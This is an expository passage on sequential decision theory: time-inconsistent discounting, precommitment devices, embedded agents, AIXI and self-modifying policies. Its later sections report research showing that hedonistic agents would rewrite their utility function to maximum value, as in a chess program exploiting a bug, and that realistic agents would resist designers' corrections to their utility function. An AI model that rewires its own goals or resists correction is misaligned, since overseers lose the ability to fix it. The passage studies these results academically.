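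The general proof uses backward induction. Let F(A) be the final state that the policy leads to from state A. If the policy is optimal and moves to A where it could have moved to B, then F(A) must be at least as good as F(B). Each choice the policy makes gives such inequalities. If they link every final state to every other in both directions, all final states must have the same utility. Otherwise, we can put two final states in the same group whenever chains of inequalities run both ways between them. The inequalities between groups never form a cycle, so we can number the groups in order and use the numbers as utilities. These utilities satisfy every inequality and are not all equal, so the policy is optimal for them. The policies that are optimal only when all final states have equal utility are therefore exactly those whose choices link all the final states in both directions.

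Arguments for consistent preferences often rely on someone exploiting the agent through a series of bad trades, but this proof doesn't. It also holds approximately when the policy makes small mistakes. If the policy always comes within some ε of the best total, each inequality holds to within ε, and the tourist's towns can differ by at most ε.

The theorem doesn't establish whether an agent's values concern only the final state. It also assumes that the agent knows the current state. An agent unsure of the current state may act differently to gather or store information, and the proof doesn't cover that case.

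Giving the tourist utilities for the earlier days as well doesn't justify her policy if they depend only on the town and the date, because the same argument applies on each day after the first. But if she values waking up where she woke the day before, her policy is optimal and makes sense. We can represent this by recording yesterday's town in the state and assigning a utility of 1 to every such morning.

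### Does a utility over histories rule anything out?

One objection to defining utility over histories is that it can make any policy optimal. We can assign a utility of 1 to histories in which the agent follows the policy and 0 to all others. Shakerinava and Rayanbakhsh use a similar device, giving a reward of +1 whenever the agent takes the action a chosen policy prescribes and −1 otherwise. The claim that an agent maximises some utility over histories is therefore compatible with any behaviour, so we can't use it to predict what the agent will do.

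This is correct about the unrestricted claim. One reply is to restrict the domain before looking at the behaviour. If we claim that the tourist cares only about where she finishes, her staying put refutes that claim. Carla's one-bit record also leaves a testable claim, because her table implies that she helps after a promise and rests otherwise, and she might do the opposite.

Another reply appeals to simplicity. The rationalising utility function is usually just the policy written out again, so it is no shorter than the policy and doesn't help predict what the agent will do in new situations. A short utility function combined with a short account of the agent's beliefs might predict a great deal. But the claim that capable agents have simple utility functions is empirical, and the theorem above doesn't support it. That claim may also be false for some people. Someone who never lies follows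 a very simple policy, but a utility function over outcomes that produced it might be complicated.

Besides a best policy, an agent's preferences include how it ranks its second and third choices and what risks it would take to get from one to another. The +1 and −1 payoffs make the chosen policy optimal but rank every other policy by how often it departs from that one, and the agent's actual ranking may be different. The objection is therefore strongest when choices are the only evidence, and weaker when we can ask Carla on Thursday how she would value a broken promise.

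### Consequences that never happen

In *Consequentialism in dynamic games*, Perea (2025) asks when utilities can represent preferences about consequences in games where several players move in turn. His first example is an argument with a friend, Barbara. You have decided to leave the room. If you think Barbara would have shouted had you stayed, you prefer to slam the door. Otherwise, you prefer to leave quietly. A complete record of what happened doesn't distinguish the two cases, because you left and Barbara never got the chance to shout. To represent this preference, a consequence has to include what Barbara would have done.

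Perea then compares two senses of caring only about consequences. In the weaker sense, a player's ranking of two strategies depends only on the probabilities of the consequences each would bring about. In the stronger sense, each consequence has a utility and the player ranks strategies by their expected utility. Game theorists normally assume the stronger sense when they write numbers at the end of each branch.

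The stronger sense implies the weaker, but not the reverse. Perea constructs a three-player game in which the first player ranks strategies consistently under every belief about the others, and meets the weaker condition. The player's comparisons imply that outcome 7 is as good as outcome 2 and 2 is as good as 8, but also that 7 is better than 1 and 1 is better than 8, so no utilities for the outcomes fit them all. This can happen because the player compares outcome 1 with 7 under one assumption about the third player and with 8 under another, and never has to compare 7 with 8 directly.

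The missing condition is that strengths of preference should add up, so that the strength of preferring 7 to 1 plus that of preferring 1 to 8 equals the strength of preferring 7 to 8 calculated by any other route. Perea proves that when consequences are complete records of the moves made, the two senses coincide if the player has only two strategies, if everyone observes all past moves, or if there are only two players and both remember what they did and knew. The proof assumes that the player's strategies have an expected-utility representation and that no strategy is weakly dominated (never better than some other strategy, and sometimes worse).

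The last assumption limits what we can conclude for problems like Omar's. The condition on observation holds if we treat chance as a second player whose moves Omar observes. But he has dominated policies, such as remaining a novice until date 2 and then starting to train, and Perea leaves open whether the result extends to such cases.

### Valuing a promise and being bound by it

If the state includes the right record, Carla's regard for promises fits into the Bellman equation. But on Saturday morning she still has every option she would have had without promising. Suppose someone offers her a concert ticket, and going is worth 12 to her even after she allows for the broken promise. Helping is worth 10, so her best choice under the equation is to go to the concert.

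If she had lent her friend her car for the whole weekend, she would have had no way to reach the concert and would have helped. Lending the car changes the transition function, because setting out for the concert no longer gets her there, whereas the promise changed only how much the results of her actions were worth. Someone who doesn't care about promises, and for whom helping is always worth 4 and resting 6, would also help if he had no alternative, even though the record of his promise wouldn't change any of his utilities.

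## When is precommitment an ordinary action?

Lending out a car is one of many outside devices people use to bind themselves. *Don't Let Me Do That!* (Kurth-Nelson and Redish, 2012) mentions the Christmas clubs of the Great Depression, which made members save throughout the year, a website that charges users' credit cards if they miss a goal, and gambling machines that switch off when players reach a limit they chose beforehand.

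The formalism represents all of these as easily as it represents a locked cupboard. The state records whether the device is in place, and some later actions are unavailable in the locked states. A deposit leaves every action available but makes some of them lose money. Strotz (1955) describes both methods in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*. A person can bind his future conduct irrevocably or arrange a penalty for his future self.

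### A lock is worthless if the evaluation never changes

We saw that Omar gains nothing by binding himself to a complete plan. The same is true of a device that only removes some options. Let A be the set of actions available in a state without the lock, and L the smaller set that the lock leaves. Suppose the lock changes nothing else. At the last date there is nothing left to choose, so the locked and open states have equal value. If the lock doesn't raise any value at date t+1, then at date t

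V_t(s, locked) = u(s,t) + max_{a in L} Σ_{s'} T(s'|s,a) V_{t+1}(s', locked)

≤ u(s,t) + max_{a in L} Σ_{s'} T(s'|s,a) V_{t+1}(s', open)

≤ u(s,t) + max_{a in A} Σ_{s'} T(s'|s,a) V_{t+1}(s', open) = V_t(s, open).

The last inequality holds because removing options can't raise a maximum. By backward induction, the lock doesn't raise the value at any date, so an agent that pays for it is worse off. The argument also covers deposits, since lowering the values of some options can't raise the maximum.

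Locks can do harm even when there is no penalty for setting them. Suppose a task adds 10 to the agent's utility and subtracts either 6 or 14, with equal probability, and the agent learns which just before starting. If it can choose, it does the task only when the amount subtracted is 6, so it expects ½ × 4 = 2. If it is locked into doing the task, it expects ½ × 4 − ½ × 4 = 0.

The proof holds only if the lock changes nothing except the agent's options. A savings account that pays extra interest on locked money may be worth having for the interest. A lock that other people can see may also change what they do, which would change the transition function. As before, the agent's evaluation must also stay the same from one date to the next.

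### A task that looks good only from a distance

Suppose Ines can complete her tax return on date 1. The work has a payoff of −6 that day, and the refund has a payoff of 10 on date 2. If she leaves the return undone, she gets 0. On any date, she counts that day's payoffs in full and all later payoffs at half. Economists call this pattern present bias, or quasi-hyperbolic discounting.

On date 0 both payoffs are in the future, so the task is worth ½ × (−6) + ½ × 10 = 2, and she wants to do it. On date 1 the −6 is immediate, so the task is worth −6 + ½ × 10 = −1, and she drops it although she has learned nothing new.

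Suppose that on date 0 Ines can pay c for a lock that makes doing the return her only option on date 1. With the lock, her total as seen from date 0 is 2 − c. Without it, the total is 0, because she will drop the task. She should buy the lock if c is below 2.

A deposit can be cheaper. If Ines will forfeit p on date 1 unless she does the return, she compares −1 with −p, so any p above 1 is enough. If she would forfeit the money only on date 2, then on date 1 she will count that loss at half, so p must be above 2. With a large enough deposit, she does the return, gets her money back and keeps the whole gain of 2, ignoring any cost of tying up the money.

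The proof still holds for each evaluation separately. Judged from date 1, the lock makes Ines worse off, at −1 instead of 0. It is worth buying on date 0 because the weights she uses then to judge date 1's choice differ from the weights she will use to make it. It's not obvious which weights should count. Strotz saw "nothing patently irrational" in a person in conflict with himself over time, provided he takes the conflict into account.

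### Naive, sophisticated and precommitted agents

A naive agent picks the plan that is best by its present evaluation and assumes it will carry the plan out. It takes the first step, then recalculates at the next date with new weights. On date 0, a naive Ines expects to do her tax return, so she sees no reason to pay for a lock.

A sophisticated agent predicts what it will do later and chooses its present action accordingly. If Ines is sophisticated, she buys the lock when it costs less than 2. If no lock is on offer, she knows on date 0 that she won't do the return.

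A precommitted agent follows the plan that was best by its first evaluation, because something binds it to that plan. If Ines could bind herself without giving anything up, she would get the full 2.

Strotz's main example is a person who has a fixed stock to consume over a period. Suppose he has 12 loaves for three days, discounts as Ines does, and gets a daily utility equal to the logarithm of the number of loaves he eats. On the first day, his best plan is to eat 6, 3 and 3. On the second day, he has 6 loaves left and now prefers to eat 4 and leave 2. Strotz calls someone who doesn't notice this inconsistency a spendthrift. With logarithmic utility, foresight alone wouldn't help, because a sophisticated agent would also eat 6, 4 and 2. He would keep to the original plan only if a device rationed the second day's bread.

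In other problems all three agents behave differently. *General Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2013) describes an agent that can take a reward of 4 immediately and nothing afterwards, or take 1 and continue. If it continues, it can take 3 at the second step and then nothing, or 1 at the second step and 3 at the third. At the first step it gives the three steps weights of 2, 1 and 2, and at the second step it gives the remaining two steps weights of 3 and 1.

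| Rewards | Value at the first step | Value of the remainder at the second step |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | – |
| 1, then 3 | 5 | 9 |
| 1, then 1, then 3 | 9 | 6 |

A naive agent continues, hoping for 9, but changes its mind at the second step and ends up with 5. A sophisticated agent foresees this and takes the 4, which is worth 8. A precommitted agent gets 9, so a lock is worth 1 to the sophisticated agent.

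Naivety can do much more harm. In another of Lattimore and Hutter's examples, the agent can collect a reward once, and the reward grows from 1/2 to 2/3, 3/4, 4/5 and so on for as long as it waits. The agent counts only the present step and the next one. At the first step it plans to wait and collect 2/3 at the second, but when the second step comes it plans to wait again and collect 3/4 at the third. It keeps waiting forever and gets nothing.

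We saw the same outcome in Hordijk and Tijms's stopping problem, but there the evaluation never changed and the utilities grew without limit. Here no reward exceeds 1, and the moving horizon causes the outcome. An agent that discounted each step by a factor of 0.9 would collect the third reward.

### Why the sophisticated agent needs two recursions

When only the discount weights change over time, we can find the precommitted plan with the ordinary Bellman equation. We fix the weights of date 0, which gives an ordinary time-indexed utility, and work backwards. An agent that isn't bound to the plan may not follow it. Lesmana and Pun (2021), in *A Subgame Perfect Equilibrium Reinforcement Learning Approach to Time-inconsistent Problems*, write that precommitted plans usually require other methods. This is true for some of the criteria they consider, such as trading off the mean of final wealth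 against its variance, because the variance isn't an expected sum of payoffs.

For the sophisticated agent we must predict each later choice with the weights of the date on which it occurs, then value the results with the weights of the present date. Let r_t(s,a) be the payoff at date t, which may depend on the action as well as the state. Let W_t(s) be the expected sum of payoffs from date t on, with no discounting, given what Ines will actually do. Her choice at date t is then

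π_t(s) = the action a that maximises r_t(s,a) + ½ Σ_{s'} T(s'|s,a) W_{t+1}(s').

To work out her choices at earlier dates, we also need

W_t(s) = r_t(s,π_t(s)) + Σ_{s'} T(s'|s,π_t(s)) W_{t+1}(s').

The second equation has no maximum because it only values a choice that the first equation has predicted. It also leaves out the ½, because from any earlier date the payoffs at dates t and t+1 both lie in the future, so Ines gives them equal weight.

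On date 2, W is 10 if she has done the return and 0 otherwise. On date 1, if she isn't locked in, she compares −6 + 5 = −1 with 0 and drops the task, so W_1(open) = 0. If she is locked in, W_1(locked) = −6 + 10 = 4. On date 0 the lock is therefore worth ½ × 4 − c = 2 − c, as before.

A single recursion would give the wrong answer. If we calculated the best value using date 1's weights and passed it back to date 0, the locked state would be worth −1 and the open state 0. Halving these numbers doesn't change their order, so the lock would look harmful even if it were free.

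Ines needs only one extra set of values because she gives all later dates the same weight. In general, we have to keep a separate set for each date of evaluation. If V^k_t(s) is the expected total from date t on, weighted as at date k, the two equations become

π_t(s) = the action a that maximises u_t(s,t) + Σ_{s'} T(s'|s,a) V^t_{t+1}(s'),

V^k_t(s) = u_k(s,t) + Σ_{s'} T(s'|s,π_t(s)) V^k_{t+1}(s'), for every k up to t.

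If u_k doesn't depend on k, the sets coincide and we are back to the ordinary Bellman equation.

The resulting policy is a subgame-perfect equilibrium in a game between successive selves. Each date has its own player, who chooses only that date's action and judges the outcome by that date's weights. No player can do better in any state, including states that never occur, by changing only their own action, given what the others do. Strotz described the same idea as choosing the best plan among those one will actually follow.

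Lattimore and Hutter prove that such a policy exists even without a last date, provided there are finitely many actions and observations, rewards are bounded, and the distant future contributes negligibly to the total. But there may be more than one such policy. In the example of the growing reward, one equilibrium is to collect at any odd-numbered step and another at any even-numbered step. In each, the agent waits if it will collect at the next step, and collects if it would otherwise wait beyond its two-step horizon. The first gives a reward of 1/2 and the second 2/3. The first self can choose the better one by waiting, but Lattimore and Hutter consider the general problem of choosing between equilibria a reason to avoid inconsistent discounting altogether.

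They also show that there are equilibrium policies that no fixed set of weights can reproduce. Suppose chance puts an agent either in their earlier problem or in a copy of it where the tempting 3 at the second step is only 1. In the earlier problem, a sophisticated agent takes 4 immediately. In the copy, it can rely on itself to continue, so it takes 1, 1 and 3. Any fixed weights that made 4 better than 1, 1 and 3 in the earlier problem would also make it better in the copy.

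### Which discount weights are consistent?

Strotz proved that when a payoff's weight depends only on its delay, a person will always keep to his plans only if each added unit of time reduces the weight by the same factor. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, Tjalling Koopmans derived this form of discounting in 1960 from the axioms that only relative delays matter and that earlier rewards are better.

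Lattimore and Hutter classify all discount weights, including those that change with the agent's age. Let d^k_t be the weight that the agent gives at date k to a reward at date t. They prove that the agent is time-consistent in every environment exactly when, for each k, there is a positive number α_k such that

d^k_t = α_k d^1_t for all t ≥ k.

Here 1 is the first date. So the ratios between the weights must stay the same. We saw with Nora's halving weights why this is enough for consistency. It is also necessary, because if the ratio between two dates' weights changes, the agent will reverse its preference between r at the earlier date and 1 at the later date, where r lies between the old and new ratios.

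Ines's tax return has the same structure. On date 0 she gives dates 1 and 2 equal weight, but on date 1 she gives date 2 half the weight of date 1. Any task with a disutility between 5 and 10 on date 1 and a reward of 10 on date 2 will therefore look worth doing on date 0 but not on date 1.

The theorem allows many kinds of discounting besides the constant factor. An agent that counts all rewards equally up to a fixed date is consistent, and so is one that gives a reward at age t a weight of 1/t². Lattimore and Hutter show that, with rewards between 0 and 1, the naive agent's loss, judged from the first date, is at most the sum of the differences between the weights used at successive dates, plus whatever rewards are still to come after a chosen cut-off date. Small departures from consistency, such as rounding errors, are therefore unlikely to do much harm.

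Ko and Huh (2026), in *Beyond the Bellman Recursion*, approach the question from the equation itself. They write D(s,t) for the discount applied at date s to a payoff at date t, with D(s,s) = 1. The recursion requires

D(s,t) = D(s,u) D(u,t) for all s ≤ u ≤ t.

Discounting from t back to s must give the same result as discounting from t to u and then from u to s. For positive weights, this is equivalent to Lattimore and Hutter's condition, with α_u = 1/D(s,u) when s is the first date. Ines's discounting violates it, because D(0,2) is ½ while D(0,1) × D(1,2) is ¼.

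Ko and Huh treat time homogeneity, the requirement that only the delay matters, as a separate property. Together the two properties imply a constant discount rate. In the abstract, Ko and Huh claim that violating either one breaks standard dynamic programming, but they qualify this in the main text. If only time homogeneity fails, the recursion still holds, but the best policy depends on the date.

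Suppose an agent discounts only because it may die, and doesn't know how high the risk is. Each day it survives gives it reason to think the risk is lower. With one choice of Ko and Huh's parameters, it gives dates 0, 1 and 2 weights of 1, 1/2 and 1/3. A hyperbolic discounter can have the same weights, so on date 0 the two agents rank all plans the same way. On date 1 the mortal agent gives date 2 a weight of 2/3, which is consistent with its date 0 weights because 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3. The hyperbolic discounter gives date 2 a weight of 1/2, and may change its plan. So we can't tell from an agent's weights on a single date whether it has a use for locking in its plan.

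When the multiplication rule fails, Ko and Huh look for an equilibrium policy instead of an optimal one. Their method avoids the recursion by simulating what follows from each decision date and adjusting that date's action directly. On a hyperbolic saving and investment problem, its average error in consumption, measured against the equilibrium, was about 0.0035, compared with 0.064 for the best of the other methods they tested.

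*Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026) explains that hyperbolic discounting causes a further problem when there is no last date. The ratio of each discount weight to the previous one approaches 1, so the Bellman step is no longer a contraction. Its proposed remedy is to keep that ratio below a fixed number less than 1 in the distant future.

### Several discount rates in one agent

Inconsistent weights can arise from consistent parts. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, imagines an agent that can work or play each day. Play is worth 0.5 on the day, and the agent discounts future play by a factor of 0.5 a day. Work is worth 0.3, with a factor of 0.9. Adding up the two gives these totals:

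| Plan | Total |
|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 |
| Always work | 3.00 |
| Play today, then always work | 3.20 |
| Play for two days, then always work | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play for exactly one day. But tomorrow the agent will face the same choice with the same numbers, so it will play again. If it is naive, it plays forever, which is the worst of the four plans.

Pitis proves that this problem is general. For arbitrary objectives with different discount factors, no combined preference can satisfy the axioms of expected utility, be time-consistent, and be indifferent between two options whenever every objective is. This holds if each objective must have some influence and the past may not affect the ranking. The proof also assumes that there are three policies, none a mixture of the other two.

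The remedy is state augmentation. We add one weight per objective to the state and multiply it each day by that objective's discount factor. After one day, play has a weight of 0.5 and work 0.9. Working forever from then on is worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.7, while playing once more and then working is worth 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.9 × 3 = 2.68, so the agent keeps to its plan.

The record works by making every later choice follow the first day's preferences. Pitis objects that preferences change and that later generations shouldn't be bound by those of their ancestors. He suggests resetting the weights every N days, or letting the influence of older weights fade gradually. In a version of the example where the agent comes to value occasional play, a slow fade leads it to play once, work for 50 days, and then play every ten days. Measured by the first day's preferences, this gives a total of 3.198, against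 3.2 if those preferences controlled every choice. The difference is small because they give the distant future very little weight.

A mixture of discount rates can also make an agent precommit. In *A reinforcement learning model of precommitment in decision making* (2010), Kurth-Nelson and Redish tested four models that learn the value of each state from experience and were designed to discount hyperbolically. A model first chose whether to keep both a small and a large reward available or to rule out the small one. If it kept both, then after 100 time steps it chose between a reward of 10 after one step and a reward of 50 after fifty steps. If it had ruled out the small reward, it could only wait for the large one.

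Three of the models never precommitted when they preferred the small reward. Kurth-Nelson and Redish prove that no model of this kind can do so if it gives each state a single value and discounting preserves the order of values. Just before the later choice, having both options is worth something between the small reward and the large one. If the small reward is worth more at that point, having both options is worth more than having only the large one, and discounting both values over the same 100 steps can't reverse their order. Our single recursion for Ines failed for the same reason.

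The fourth model consists of 1,000 components, each with its own constant discount factor, and acts on the average of their values. At the later choice it took the small reward 5.2 times as often as the large one, yet at the earlier choice it ruled out the small reward 2.3 times as often as it kept both options. No component behaves this way alone, because any component that prefers the small reward also prefers to keep it available. The components that discount steeply dominate the average when the small reward is near, but 100 steps earlier their values are close to zero.

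Under the hyperbolic formula that the model approximates, precommitting is better only if the agent can do it more than about ten steps before the later choice. Kurth-Nelson and Redish compare this with Rachlin and Green's 1972 experiments, in which some pigeons chose to make unavailable a small immediate reward that they would otherwise have taken. The pigeons did this more often when the delay before the choice was longer.

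The model's behaviour also depends on small details of the discount curve. With 100 components instead of 1,000, it no longer precommitted in one test, but raising the slowest component's discount factor from 0.99 to 0.999 made it precommit again. This makes it hard to use a rough estimate of how steeply someone discounts to predict whether they will use a commitment device.

The model is sophisticated in the sense defined above, because the value it learns for the open choice reflects what it actually does there. But it learns that value by trial and error, without reasoning about its future self. Kurth-Nelson and Redish note in their 2012 review that nobody knows how far precommitment in people and animals depends on insight into their own impulsiveness.

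The device can be inside the body. In one example from the 2010 paper, a heroin addict takes methadone, knowing that it will block heroin's euphoria. Kurth-Nelson and Redish count the addict's brain chemistry as part of the external environment. The formalism can treat methadone like a lock because it changes what taking heroin leads to.

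## What changes when the agent's brain is part of the world state?

Taking methadone changes the consequences of taking heroin. A resolution instead changes the brain that will choose between actions, while the consequences of each action stay the same. To represent a resolution, we need to include the brain in the state.

We can write the world state as s = (e,b), where b is the machinery that physically determines what the agent does next and e is everything else. For a person, b is roughly the brain, and for a robot it is the program and its memory. Making a resolution changes b, which is as much a physical event as turning a key.

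### No free action remains

If b settles what the agent does, some function g gives the action for each state of the brain, so a = g(b). Putting this into the transition function gives

P(e',b' | e,b) = T(e',b' | e,b,g(b)).

The right-hand side contains only e and b, so the next state, or at least its probability, depends on the present state alone. This is still true if the brain works partly at random, because b then fixes the probability of each action. The Bellman equation becomes

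V_t(e,b) = u(e,b,t) + Σ T(e',b' | e,b,g(b)) V_{t+1}(e',b'),

where the sum runs over all next states. The maximum has disappeared because only one action can occur.

On date 1, doing her tax return looks worse to Ines than leaving it undone, though she had meant to do it. Her brain is in a state b with g(b) = *drop*. The original equation compares dropping the return with doing it, but nobody whose brain is in state b does the return. If she did it, her brain would have to be in another state, such as one in which she had made a resolution, cared more about the refund, or had misread the deadline. She would do the return on date 1 in any of these states, but what she does next year may depend on which one she was in. So we can't say what follows from her doing the return until we specify the state of her brain.

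If Ines doesn't know the state of her own brain, both actions are possible as far as she knows, even though the full state allows only one. This puts her in the same position as Emmy, the agent that Demski and Garrabrant place inside its environment.

With b in the state, Ines has nothing left to choose. If we took b out, the action would be free, and e would be enough to work out what each action leads to. But we couldn't represent what a resolution does. Two mornings with the same e can go differently if Ines made a resolution before one of them, so e isn't enough to predict which action she will take. She needs that prediction on date 0, just as Omar needed to know whether he would quit as a trainee.

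### What is a resolution worth?

Suppose Ines has no lock, but on date 0 she can resolve to do the return. The resolution takes no effort, nobody else knows about it, and she wouldn't feel guilty about breaking it. It changes only b.

The resolution's worth depends on what we assume about her on date 1. If she chooses afresh, using that day's weights, she drops the return whether or not she resolved to do it, so the resolution is worth 0. If her altered brain determines her action instead, she does the return, and the resolution is worth 2 by the weights of date 0, the same as a free lock.

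The Bellman equation builds in the first assumption. Suppose that utility depends only on e and the date, and that what happens outside the brain depends only on e and the action. At the last date the value is u(e,N), which doesn't involve b. If V_{t+1} doesn't involve b either, then

V_t(e,b) = u(e,t) + max_a Σ_{e'} P(e'|e,a) V_{t+1}(e'),

and b has dropped out here too. By backward induction, two states that differ only in the agent's brain have the same value at every date. No resolution can then be worth anything, however firm it is, and one that takes any effort is a waste. The same holds for the two recursions we used for sophisticated agents, because they also predict each later choice by taking a maximum that doesn't involve b.

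The second condition fails if other people can tell what Ines has resolved to do and respond to it. Even when the condition holds, the conclusion follows only because the equation assumes that Ines will always pick the maximising action, whatever state her brain is in.

Which assumption fits Ines is an empirical question. Suppose we find that she does 70% of the unpleasant tasks she has resolved to do and 10% of similar tasks when she has made no resolution. Then a resolution raises the chance that she does the return by 0.6 and is worth 0.6 × 2 = 1.2. Her record could mislead us, because she may resolve mainly when she already expects to succeed. We would have better evidence if she tossed a coin to decide when to resolve. We would also want to keep the resolutions private, since fear of embarrassment works like a deposit and would lead even someone who chooses afresh to do the task.

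If the agent is a computer program, we may be able to inspect it to see whether its resolutions bind it. They constrain its actions as a lock would if the routine that picks actions carries out whatever resolutions are stored, but they have no effect on its actions if that routine never reads them.

A resolution might also work by changing Ines's evaluation. If it raised the weight she gives on date 1 to the following day from 0.5 to 0.7, the return would be worth −6 + 7 = 1 to her on date 1. She would choose afresh and still do it. So a resolution could change her rule of action either directly or by changing what she wants.

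### Keeping the decider outside the state

One fix is to put only part of the agent's mind into the state. *Agents Over Cartesian World Models* describes such a model, named after Descartes's separation of mind and matter. It consists of four components, which are environmental states, observations, actions, and internal states such as memories. Four maps connect them. The environment produces an observation, which leads to an internal state, which leads to an action, which changes the environment. Utility is time-indexed and can be defined over any of the four components, so an agent may care only about an internal state such as inner peace.

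The agent chooses the map from internal states to actions. The map isn't part of the state, so the maximum makes sense again. Ines's memory of having resolved can be an internal state that her choice depends on. But under the best map, she still takes the best action in each internal state. If the return is worth −1 on date 1, she drops it whether or not she remembers a resolution. This repair makes her action free again by restoring the assumption that made resolutions worthless.

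*Agents Over Cartesian World Models* models weakness of will in people who pursue good outcomes in some mental states and act from habit in others. Its utility function values outcomes in the first kind of state and actions in the second. We could treat Ines the same way by adding a bonus x for doing the return when she has resolved to. She will do it if x is above 1, but the resolution would then be worth 2 + x/2 on date 0, which is more than 2.5. The model would predict her behaviour but overstate the resolution's value to her, because the bonus is there only to produce that behaviour.

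The post itself raises the objection that no such boundary exists in reality, since agents are made of the same matter as everything else. It offers some reassurance by noting that people kept acting after they learned they were made of atoms. This is evidence that agents can keep functioning after this discovery, but not that their calculations were right.

AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal learning agent, places the whole agent outside the environment. It considers every computable environment, gives more weight to those with shorter programs, and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) describes AIXI as believing that nothing in the environment can overwrite its policy.

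The obvious change is to use one model for both the agent and its environment. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence (2025)* explains that a separated agent assumes one program for itself and another for its environment, while an embedded agent assumes a single program that generates both. Wyeth and Hutter study a version of AIXI that treats its own actions as part of the sequence it is trying to predict. They prove that it can fail to learn even an environment that repeats each action back to it. The failure occurs on a specially constructed sequence of actions, and they don't know whether the agent would ever produce such a sequence. They also prove that rescaling the agent's probabilities to add up to 1 lets it learn any deterministic environment.

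A more basic limitation for our purposes is that the agent still picks its actions by maximising, and this maximisation is harder to compute than anything its model can represent. The model therefore contains a prediction of the agent's actions but not the process that chooses them.

### Making the next program part of the action

*Agents Over Cartesian World Models* warns that an agent might start to count becoming a different type of agent as one of its actions. The second repair includes this kind of action by design. At each date, the agent chooses both what to do in the world and which program will make its next choice.

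Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, defines a policy as a rule that takes the history so far and returns an action and a next policy. The value of a policy π after history h is

v(π,h) = u(h) + γ v(π',ha'),

where a' and π' are the action and the successor that π returns, and γ is a constant discount factor. The value after an action is an average over the observations that may follow. Hibbard's agent, π*, always returns the pair with the highest value.

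He proves that π* always chooses itself as its successor. Suppose some other policy would do strictly better after some action. Then it must still do strictly better after some observation that follows. But π* would return the best available pair at that point, so no policy could do better. The proof assumes that the environment can't read or alter the agent's program, that the agent changes programs only for a strict gain, and that the discount factor is constant. Ines's discount factor isn't constant, so the proof doesn't imply that she should leave her brain unchanged.

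*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) studies the same idea in more detail. In its model, an action is a pair (ǎ_t, π_{t+1}), where ǎ_t acts on the world and π_{t+1} is the policy that will choose at the next step. The first policy therefore chooses only the first action, and if it picks a bad successor, it cannot intervene later.

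The agent can't choose its successor from all possible policies. Each possible successor would need its own action, but a policy assigns an action to every history, so there are more policies than actions. The model avoids this problem by letting the agent choose from a set of names, such as the texts of computer programs, which leaves some policies without a name.

In a second version of the model, the agent chooses its next utility function, and its next policy is whatever is optimal for that function. These two versions match the two ways Ines's resolution might work.

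Everitt and colleagues assume that utilities lie between 0 and 1 at each step, and that neither utilities nor observations depend on which modifications the agent has made. They let the agent make any modification at any time, which overstates what real agents can do. Learning doesn't count as modification, because a single policy can specify different responses to different experiences.

### Three ways to value a new program

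Let π be the agent's current policy, π' the successor it is considering, u_t its current utility function and u_{t+1} the one it would have next. Everitt and colleagues compare three ways of valuing an action. In simplified notation, with E for the expected value, they are

hedonistic: E[u_{t+1} + γ V^π],

ignorant: E[u_t + γ V_t^π],

realistic: E[u_t + γ V_t^{π'}].

A hedonistic agent judges each future step by the utility function it will have then. An ignorant agent uses its current utility function but predicts its future actions from its current policy, as if modifying itself had no effect on them. A realistic agent also uses its current utility function, but predicts that its successor will choose those actions.

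We can try these on Omar, who is a novice at date 0, has decided to train, and can also choose his next program. He can keep his present program, install one that quits whenever he is a trainee, or install a utility function that gives 10 to every state. With the last option, he would have no reason to prefer one action to another, so suppose he then quits and stays a novice.

| Next program | Hedonistic | Ignorant | Realistic |
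|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the present one | 19.6 | 19.6 | 19.6 |
| Quit whenever a trainee | 19.6 | 19.6 | 6 |
| Value every state at 10 | 32 | 19.6 | 6 |

The hedonistic figure of 32 is his 2 for date 0 plus 10 for each of the other three dates. By his original utilities, he would get only 6.

Everitt and colleagues prove that this pattern is general. For a hedonistic agent, it is always optimal to install a utility function that gives every situation the maximum utility. They imagine a program that plays chess through a text interface and finds a bug that lets it rewrite its own utility function. If the program is hedonistic, it uses the bug and no longer needs to win. The result also holds for a hedonistic agent that correctly predicts its successor's actions, so the problem is which utility function the agent uses, not a lack of foresight.

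An ignorant agent is indifferent between modifications. It won't seek out a bad program, but nothing stops it from installing one by accident.

The theorem about realistic agents is more reassuring. If the first policy is optimal by the realistic value function, then every policy the agent later adopts acts as well as the first one would have, judged by the original utility function. To prove this, suppose the current policy is optimal and a possible successor would do worse after some observation. The agent gives every observation a positive probability, so choosing that successor would lower its expected total utility. An optimal policy therefore wouldn't choose it, so the next policy is also optimal, and the same argument applies at each later step.

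This goes further than Hibbard's result, which relies on the agent keeping its program when there is a tie. A realistic agent can break ties in any way and will still make only harmless changes, such as switching to a faster program that behaves identically. The theorem covers only situations that the agent reaches, so a successor may be bad at handling situations that can't arise, just as some of Omar's optimal policies were.

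The ignorant and realistic functions correspond to our two assumptions about Ines. An ignorant Ines predicts the same behaviour on date 1 whether or not she resolves, so the resolution is worth 0 whether she expects to do the return or to drop it. A realistic Ines compares a brain that will drop the return with one that will do it, so she values the resolution at 2. The second repair can therefore represent precommitment that works by changing one's own mind.

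A realistic Ines can gain from changing her program. The theorem that realistic agents gain nothing from such changes doesn't apply to her, because it assumes that the first program is already optimal in every situation by the first evaluation. Her program isn't, because on date 1 it would drop a task that she values on date 0. Everitt and colleagues also prove that any chain of successive programs is worth exactly as much, by the first utility function, as some single ordinary policy over world actions. Choosing successors can therefore never achieve more than the ordinary optimum, and can help only an agent that would otherwise fall short of it.

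Everitt and colleagues point out some less welcome consequences of this. An agent that sometimes tries inferior actions to learn may replace itself with one that doesn't, since exploring lowers its expected utility. A realistic agent will also resist its designers' attempts to correct its utility function if they gave it the wrong one.

The theorem also assumes that the agent knows which of its actions modify it and how. A robot on Mars that drives into a rock and damages its computer has changed its own future policy without choosing to. People are probably more like this robot than like the agent in the theorem, since Ines can hardly know in detail what making a resolution does to her brain.

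### When the agent is only nearly rational

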